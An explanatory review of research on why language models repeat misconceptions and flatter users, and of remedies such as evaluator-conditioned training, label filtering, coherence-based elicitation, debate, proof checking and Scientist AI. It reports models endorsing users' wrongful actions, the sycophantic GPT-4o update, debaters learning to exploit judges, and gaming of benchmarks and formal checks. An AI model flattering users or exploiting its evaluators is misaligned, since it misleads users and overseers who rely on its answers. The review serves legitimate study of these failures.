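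TruthfulQA has 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people would answer falsely. The researchers tested a first batch on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 without testing them.

The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. "No comment" counted as truthful, so Lin and colleagues also measured how many answers were both true and informative. The model gave such answers to 21% of the questions, and the human to 87%.

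Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The smaller models did better partly because they had learned less and gave vaguer answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which didn't allow vague answers. No model did significantly better than guessing on that version.

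The researchers had dropped questions that GPT-3 got right, so that model was bound to score poorly. But they had not filtered the questions with GPT-Neo/J, and its larger versions also did worse than its smaller ones. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Rewording the original questions made little difference.

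These checks make imitation a much better explanation than awkward phrasing, but they are indirect, because nobody trained the same models on text without the misconceptions. The answer key is also imperfect. Two outside checkers each disagreed with 6% or 7% of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the checkers' own mistakes.

The decline with size has since reversed, as Ren and colleagues noted, probably in part because later stages of training reward accurate answers. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have learned the answers from discussions of the benchmark.

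Some of the improvement could also come from test-taking tricks. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without access to the questions. For example, several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so the odd one out was more likely to be right. The benchmark's creators then released a version with one true and one false answer per question. According to *DISCO* (2025), it has 791 questions because they also removed outdated ones.

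Larger models can still be worse at resisting falsehoods in the prompt. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested models with prompts that included examples following a misleading rule. In the Qwen3 family, larger models trained only on text prediction were better at learning from examples in general but also tended to be more easily misled. Among the leading models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol stuck to reality 55% of the time, and the others 14% to 45%. Here, the error comes from the prompt instead of training, and users usually want a model to follow examples.

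A high score on TruthfulQA today is good evidence that a model doesn't repeat the well-known misconceptions in the benchmark. It is weak evidence about mistakes that experts share, because Lin and colleagues could include only questions whose true answers were already available from reliable sources.

### How often chatbots side with the user

A chatbot's users also evaluate its answers, and they may be wrong about their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models took the user's side. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided against the poster.

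Their main measure is the endorsement rate:

replies that explicitly approve / (replies that explicitly approve + replies that explicitly disapprove)

The paper reports that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but that figure is a difference in percentage points. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user in 39% of cases and the models in about 87%, a difference of 48 points. The models therefore endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did, whereas a relative increase of 49% would have put them at 58%.

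The models endorsed the poster in 51% of the Reddit posts and the human rate was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated. Stanford (2026) explains that the figure of 49 covers the advice questions and the Reddit posts together, which fits because 49 lies between 48 and 51. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* also describes the paper's chart in percentage points. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful statements, with no human figure for comparison.

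The endorsement rate excludes the majority of replies because they don't clearly take a side. The last column here is calculated from the counts for the advice questions in the preprint of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025).

| Source of the replies | Endorsement rate | Replies left out | Explicit endorsements as a share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 39% | 68% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 86% | 11% |
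| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 77% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 79% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 57% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 58% | 40% |

When all replies are counted, most models still endorse users more often than people do, but the gap is much smaller for several of them, and Mistral-7B falls slightly below the human rate. On the Reddit posts, the models' rates ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models.

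The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers selected the posts, and individual readers would not have been unanimous. Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used paid online workers as the baseline. Both comparisons show that models side with the user where a human majority doesn't, but they measure models against fallible, mostly American judges, not against an established moral truth.

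### Why users reward agreement

In three further experiments, a chatbot either agreed or disagreed with each of 2,405 participants about a personal conflict. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with the chatbot over eight rounds.

People who received agreeable replies felt more in the right, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on a seven-point scale, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more likely to want to use the model again. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

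A developer who trained a model on such ratings would tend to reward it for siding with users who were in the wrong. But the experiments had no neutral condition. The researchers told the disagreeing chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and in the live chats they deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. Some users may have preferred the agreeable chatbot because the other one was unfair to them.

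The study also did not train any models. It found that chatbots agree with users and that users like agreement, but chatbots may have learned to agree from sources other than user approval, such as supportive replies in human text or polite examples that developers wrote. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for user satisfaction has probably already made models more agreeable. This inference is reasonable, but they did not test it.

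Developers may sometimes choose flattery. The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said a team deliberately trained a chatbot to flatter users after they reacted badly to its honest assessments of their personalities. In that case, users' approval influenced the model through its developers' decision as well as through any automatic score.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest public case of training on user ratings is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

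OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past chats, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable replies, so the added reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

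A small change in weights can have a large effect of this kind. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the frank reply scores higher when w is below 25%. Above 25%, training favours flattery, although neither the users nor the main reward has changed.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop it. The results of the company's standard tests looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy specifically. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the strength of the user trial. That trial was a poor check for sycophancy because, if users prefer flattery, they will favour a flattering model in testing for the same reason that they rate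 it highly in training.

This is better evidence about causes than a survey of finished chatbots, because the same product changed soon after a known change in its training. But several things changed at once, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases. The account includes no measurements of the model's sycophancy before and after, and no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs ratings.

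## Tests of remedies

OpenAI dealt with its sycophantic update by restoring the previous model. To prevent such an update, a developer has to change some part of training, such as the information the model has about its evaluator, the labels it learns from, who supplies those labels, or what the model predicts. Researchers have tested most of these changes on tasks with known answers, so they can check whether a remedy makes a model more accurate or only changes which evaluators approve of its answers.

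### Telling the model who is judging

A model that learns from a gullible evaluator usually has no information about whether the evaluator is gullible. Harris and colleagues' method, evaluation-conditioned training, adds a description of the evaluator to the prompt in each training example. The model can then learn that this kind of evaluator rewards agreement, rather than that all evaluators do. After training, the prompt describes an evaluator who can't be fooled.

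They tested this on one-digit addition. A user proposes an answer, and the model, Qwen2.5 7B, says whether it is right. Each simulated evaluator has a suggestibility s, which was between 0.5 and 1.5 in training and determines the reward:

| Model's verdict | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 1 or s, whichever is larger | s |
| "Incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

When the user is wrong, agreeing gets a higher reward than telling the truth if the evaluator's suggestibility, s, is above 1. After training, the researchers gave the model a label it had never seen, for an evaluator with no suggestibility. The rate of wrongful agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels and 47.6% for models trained with shuffled labels, so adding text to the prompt did not help by itself. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. However, the method worked in only six of nine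 runs, and in the other three the model kept agreeing with users.

The test was also easier than it looks. The untrained model already agreed wrongly 47.4% of the time, so training without labels didn't cause the sycophancy or cure it. The reward formula suggests why. If s is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, agreeing with a mistaken user gets an average reward of 1, the same as correcting the user, so training does little to change a model that isn't given s. A model that is given s trains on many examples in which the truth gets the higher reward, and it only has to extend that pattern to an even stricter evaluator. A harder test would reward agreement over truth in every training example.

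In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer political questions from replies with a progressive or conservative slant, each labelled with its slant. When the researchers then asked for unbiased replies, 64.8% were even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The model scored 82.0% before the biased training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. However, it refused more often before that training, in 8.7% of cases compared with 0.5%. Harris and colleagues treat these figures as a rough indication, because a Claude model judged the replies and a closely related one had written the training replies.

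The developer must be able to describe the evaluator's faults, and the model must work out what an evaluator without those faults would reward. That is easy for one-digit sums. But if code has a bug that no engineer can find, a model might take "an evaluator who can't be fooled" to mean a very careful engineer, who would still miss the bug. The Alignment Research Center made the same objection to contest entries that relied on a series of increasingly careful evaluators.

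### Sorting the labels

Copying the evaluator's errors on yes/no questions would no longer raise the score if a developer could discard every label that is more likely wrong than right. *Trust Functions* describes a way to estimate which labels those are. A trust function is a small network that uses a weak supervisor's internal activity at the end of its answer to estimate the chance that the answer is right. The researchers train it on a dataset with known answers, apply it to a different dataset, and train the student model only on the labels it rates most likely to be right.

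On general-knowledge questions, 98% of the labels that passed the filter were right, although the supervisor, Qwen3 0.6B, averaged 52.6% on these tests. The table shows the accuracy of the largest student in each of two model families.

| | OLMo 2 13B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
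| Trained on trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

In five of eight supervisor-student pairs, trusted labels did as well as correct ones, within statistical error. They did better in one pair and worse in two.

The paper measures recovery from the student's accuracy before training. The OLMo student recovers 12% of the possible gain from randomly chosen labels and 96% from trusted ones. Burns and colleagues had earlier measured recovery from the supervisor's accuracy. On their scale, the same student would score 83% with randomly chosen labels and 81% with no training, because it was already far better than its supervisor before training. A high recovery figure on their scale can therefore be a poor measure of what the student learned from the labels.

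Filtering made less difference in competition mathematics. A Qwen3 8B student whose supervisor solved about 4% of the problems improved from 18.9% to 26.6% with trusted solutions, compared with 26.0% with randomly chosen solutions and 27.4% with correct answers.

Trust functions work well on new datasets with the same question format, but less well when the format changes, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. More fundamentally, they rely on the supervisor's internal activity, which isn't available when the supervisor is a person. A developer could train a similar filter on the questions and the person's labels, but this would require examples in which someone had already found the person's mistakes, and undiscovered mistakes may follow a different pattern.

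### Using the model's own consistency

Unsupervised elicitation uses no outside labels. It assumes that a model trained on a great deal of text has already learned something about which answers are correct, and that further training only has to bring this out. The confidence loss also relied on what the student had already learned, but it strengthened the student's answers one at a time, while the newer methods search for a set of answers that fit together.

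*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced one called Internal Coherence Maximization. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α · P − I.

To calculate P, the method hides each label in turn, has the model predict it from all the others, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the hidden labels. The term I counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as true. The weight α sets how much predictability affects the score. Without I, the method could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

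The search starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, so that it doesn't get stuck on a poor solution.

Llama 3 models trained on the resulting labels did as well as models trained on correct labels at checking mathematics solutions and judging answers to TruthfulQA. They did better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies. The method reached 80% accuracy at guessing a blogger's gender, the same as training on correct labels, compared with 60% for the labels from five people. The researchers also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. Overall, it scored about as well as an assistant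 trained with the company's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. These scores came from the reward model of a larger Claude model, so they don't measure accuracy directly.

The main objection is that a consistent falsehood can also get a high score. Suppose the questions are about superstitions, and the labels mark "seven years of bad luck" and every similar answer as true. These labels don't contradict one another, and a few of them are enough to predict the rest. Whether the method selects the true labels or the superstitious ones then depends on which set the model can predict more easily.

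*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for optimism about coherence, which it treats as a preference for answers with a short description under the pretrained model. Because that model is the best available approximation of the data, this preference gives a better worst-case guarantee than any other available one. But most of the data is human writing, so a common misconception may also have a short description.

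In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether ordinary training favours truth over falsehood when both are equally common. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one his error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

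When the errors were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, and the smaller models didn't prefer the truth either. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, making the choice of error learnable lowered the score from about 55% to 43%. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution. The largest of the small models scored 55.6% against this rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for the result.

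These models had only the contradictory problems to learn from, whereas a large language model could compare a false rule with the rest of its training data. Larger models can still settle on the wrong pattern, as Canavan and colleagues found with Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, the prompt included a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. With a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

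Unbalanced data caused further problems. The researchers tested whether the methods could distinguish safe computer commands from malicious ones after training on data in which at least 99% of the examples were safe, as would often be the case in practice. Only one method scored above 0.75, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. That method, a probe trained on labelled examples of a much easier task, reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, because developers would use these methods when nobody has the answers to check against.

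### Helping the judge

Developers can keep the human or model judge but give it help. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers before the judge decides. The hope is that the judge can confirm a flaw pointed out by a debater more easily than find it alone. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, whether right or wrong.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In the debate condition, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy instead of debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

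Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so part of the debate group's 16-point rise comes from its low starting point. After reading the arguments, that group was about 9 points more accurate than the consultancy group. Accuracy on related questions that the models hadn't debated rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper attributes this rise to debate, but it is well within what chance could produce (p = 1.0). Combining several people's votes with different weights gave the best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%.

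Debate also helped in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where it raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy, in which people hear only one side, lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% among those who started with mainstream beliefs.

Results with model judges are less consistent. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. This inconsistency is a practical problem because training needs far more judgments than people can give.

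In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles whose answers a program can check. One model proposed a solution and defended it, a second model acted as a critic and could agree or object, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They ran this with five combinations of models and compared it with a version that had no critic.

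The critic helped in three of the five combinations. The judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in these, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. What Rad and colleagues call J, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, must therefore have risen by roughly the same amount. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. These two problems plausibly explain why the critic didn't help there, but five combinations are too few to establish this.

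One round of criticism produced most of the benefit, and letting the models reply to each other made no measurable difference. The method therefore needs less computation than a full debate. But a critic can help only with errors that it notices and the judge can confirm, so it won't correct a misconception that it shares with the judge.

Adding judges doesn't always solve this either. When Carro and colleagues had similar model judges discuss a question, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. In more varied groups, the pattern reversed.

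None of these experiments trained the debaters to win, and training could teach them to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trained models through debate. Wells and colleagues found that accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found less exploitation of the reward than in ordinary training with a model's feedback. Debate may therefore improve on a single judge without removing the incentive to mislead.

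### Replacing the judge with an exact check

On some tasks, a developer can reward a model without relying on anyone's opinion of its answers. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a proof, both written in a formal language, and tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. If training rewards a proof only when Lean accepts it, a model gains nothing by sounding convincing or by predicting what a mathematician would believe.

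Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers using the formula for the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent is not bounded by any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both proofs have Lean versions, so people can know that the formal statement is true without following the argument.

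Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions. If the definition of a calculation had accidentally prohibited using an intermediate result twice, Lean would still accept a valid proof of that version, but the theorem would be weaker and the original problem would remain open. Small surprises like this are common in formal languages. For example, Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0 for natural numbers, because their subtraction stops at zero.

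A proof checker lets the human evaluator judge a much shorter statement instead of a long argument. If people write the statement before the model starts, the model can't choose a version that exploits their mistakes. If the model also translates the problem into formal language, it could learn to produce statements that are easier to prove but look right to whoever checks the translation.

Measured outcomes cover more subjects than proofs do, but they arrive late, and a model's answer may influence some of them, though not others, such as whether it rains tomorrow. If a widely read model earns points for correctly forecasting a run on a bank, its forecast may frighten customers into withdrawing their money, so the model can be right by causing the run.

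Most requests to a chatbot have no proof or measured outcome to check the answer against. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Elasky and colleagues likewise say that AI lags in creative writing and the design of scientific experiments. One would expect such a gap if exact checks train models better than fallible judges do.

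The gap between models' performance on tasks with exact checks and on open-ended tasks is weak evidence that they are copying their evaluators on the open-ended ones. Exact checks are also inexpensive to run, so developers can use them on many more attempts, and a model might lag in open-ended work simply because it has had less useful practice. The gap is also harder to measure than it seems, because fallible judges score the open-ended work. A model that had learned to please them would get higher scores than its work deserved, which would make the gap look smaller.

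### Predicting what is true instead of what people say

A different approach still learns mainly from human writing but changes what the model learns to predict from it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It treats the truth of a claim as a hidden cause of what people say about it, alongside other causes such as lies and mistakes. The system has no goals of its own and only estimates probabilities.

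*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the training in more detail. The developers first rewrite the training text. If a forum post says that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the rewritten version says that a certain user made this claim on a certain date. Only information such as measurements, proofs and program outputs remains as plain statements of fact. 80,000 Hours explains that these will be a small part of the data.

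The system then has to explain why people wrote what they did. Whenever someone claims that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, the possible explanations must include that the claim is true. The system estimates the probability of this hidden fact from all the data together. Unlike an ordinary text predictor, it lets a user later ask separately about the fact itself and about what a person would say about it, and the answers may differ.

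Suppose the system starts with even odds on the arthritis claim, and a health website has an 80% chance of repeating the claim if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Ten websites repeat it. A careful measurement then gives a result that is 20 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

| How the system explains the ten websites | Probability of the claim before the measurement | After |
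|---|---|---|
| They reached their conclusions independently | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| They all copied one source | 73% | 12% |

The system needs to separate claims from facts and also work out which websites copied from others. If it wrongly treats the websites as independent, it stays almost certain of a claim that the measurement contradicts.

Im and Grigas proved that errors in faulty labels can't be detected from the labels alone. The same limit applies when people's statements are the only evidence on a subject. The system's answer then depends on its starting assumptions, and rewriting the text doesn't change that.

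The system could also learn the wrong meaning for its hidden facts. A variable labelled "knuckle cracking causes arthritis" could come to mean "people generally believe this", which would make the system a human simulator again. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to learn the intended meaning because a single fact can explain many statements in different places more compactly than imitation can. They also expect the distinction between facts and claims to carry over to subjects with few direct measurements. They describe both as premises that need empirical validation.

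Those premises are plausible where errors are scattered, but less so where many people share a misconception, because the misconception can also explain many statements at once. Krestnikov's small models usually didn't prefer the truth to a consistent false rule, but they had no hidden variables, so the result is at most a hint about how a Scientist AI would behave. The 2026 paper specifies what the method for rewriting the text must achieve but doesn't provide a complete algorithm.

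Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. This is a reasonable warning that a system without goals can still give the answers its evaluator would give, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI would do so. Their theorem about correct labels assumes that an evaluator scores the model's answers and that the training method doesn't favour honest models over simulators. Scientist AI is meant to learn by explaining a fixed collection of data, and its designers argue that this does favour honesty. The theorem assumes the opposite, so it can't settle whether they are right.

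The two groups disagree less than this may suggest. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both papers, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully solve the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. The system must put its explanations into words, and training penalises explanations whose stated probabilities don't support the conclusion. But the system might still know things it can't express. In a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the design is enough for safety because such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. That conclusion depends on the same untested premises.

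Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build the system. The research on LawZero's website in late November 2026 included an experiment on whether language models can detect disturbances in their own internal activity, but apparently no test of whether a model trained in the proposed way reports facts instead of common beliefs. One could test this by training a small model on text in which a misconception is common and a few measurements contradict it, then asking the model about the fact. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's actions could cause harm.
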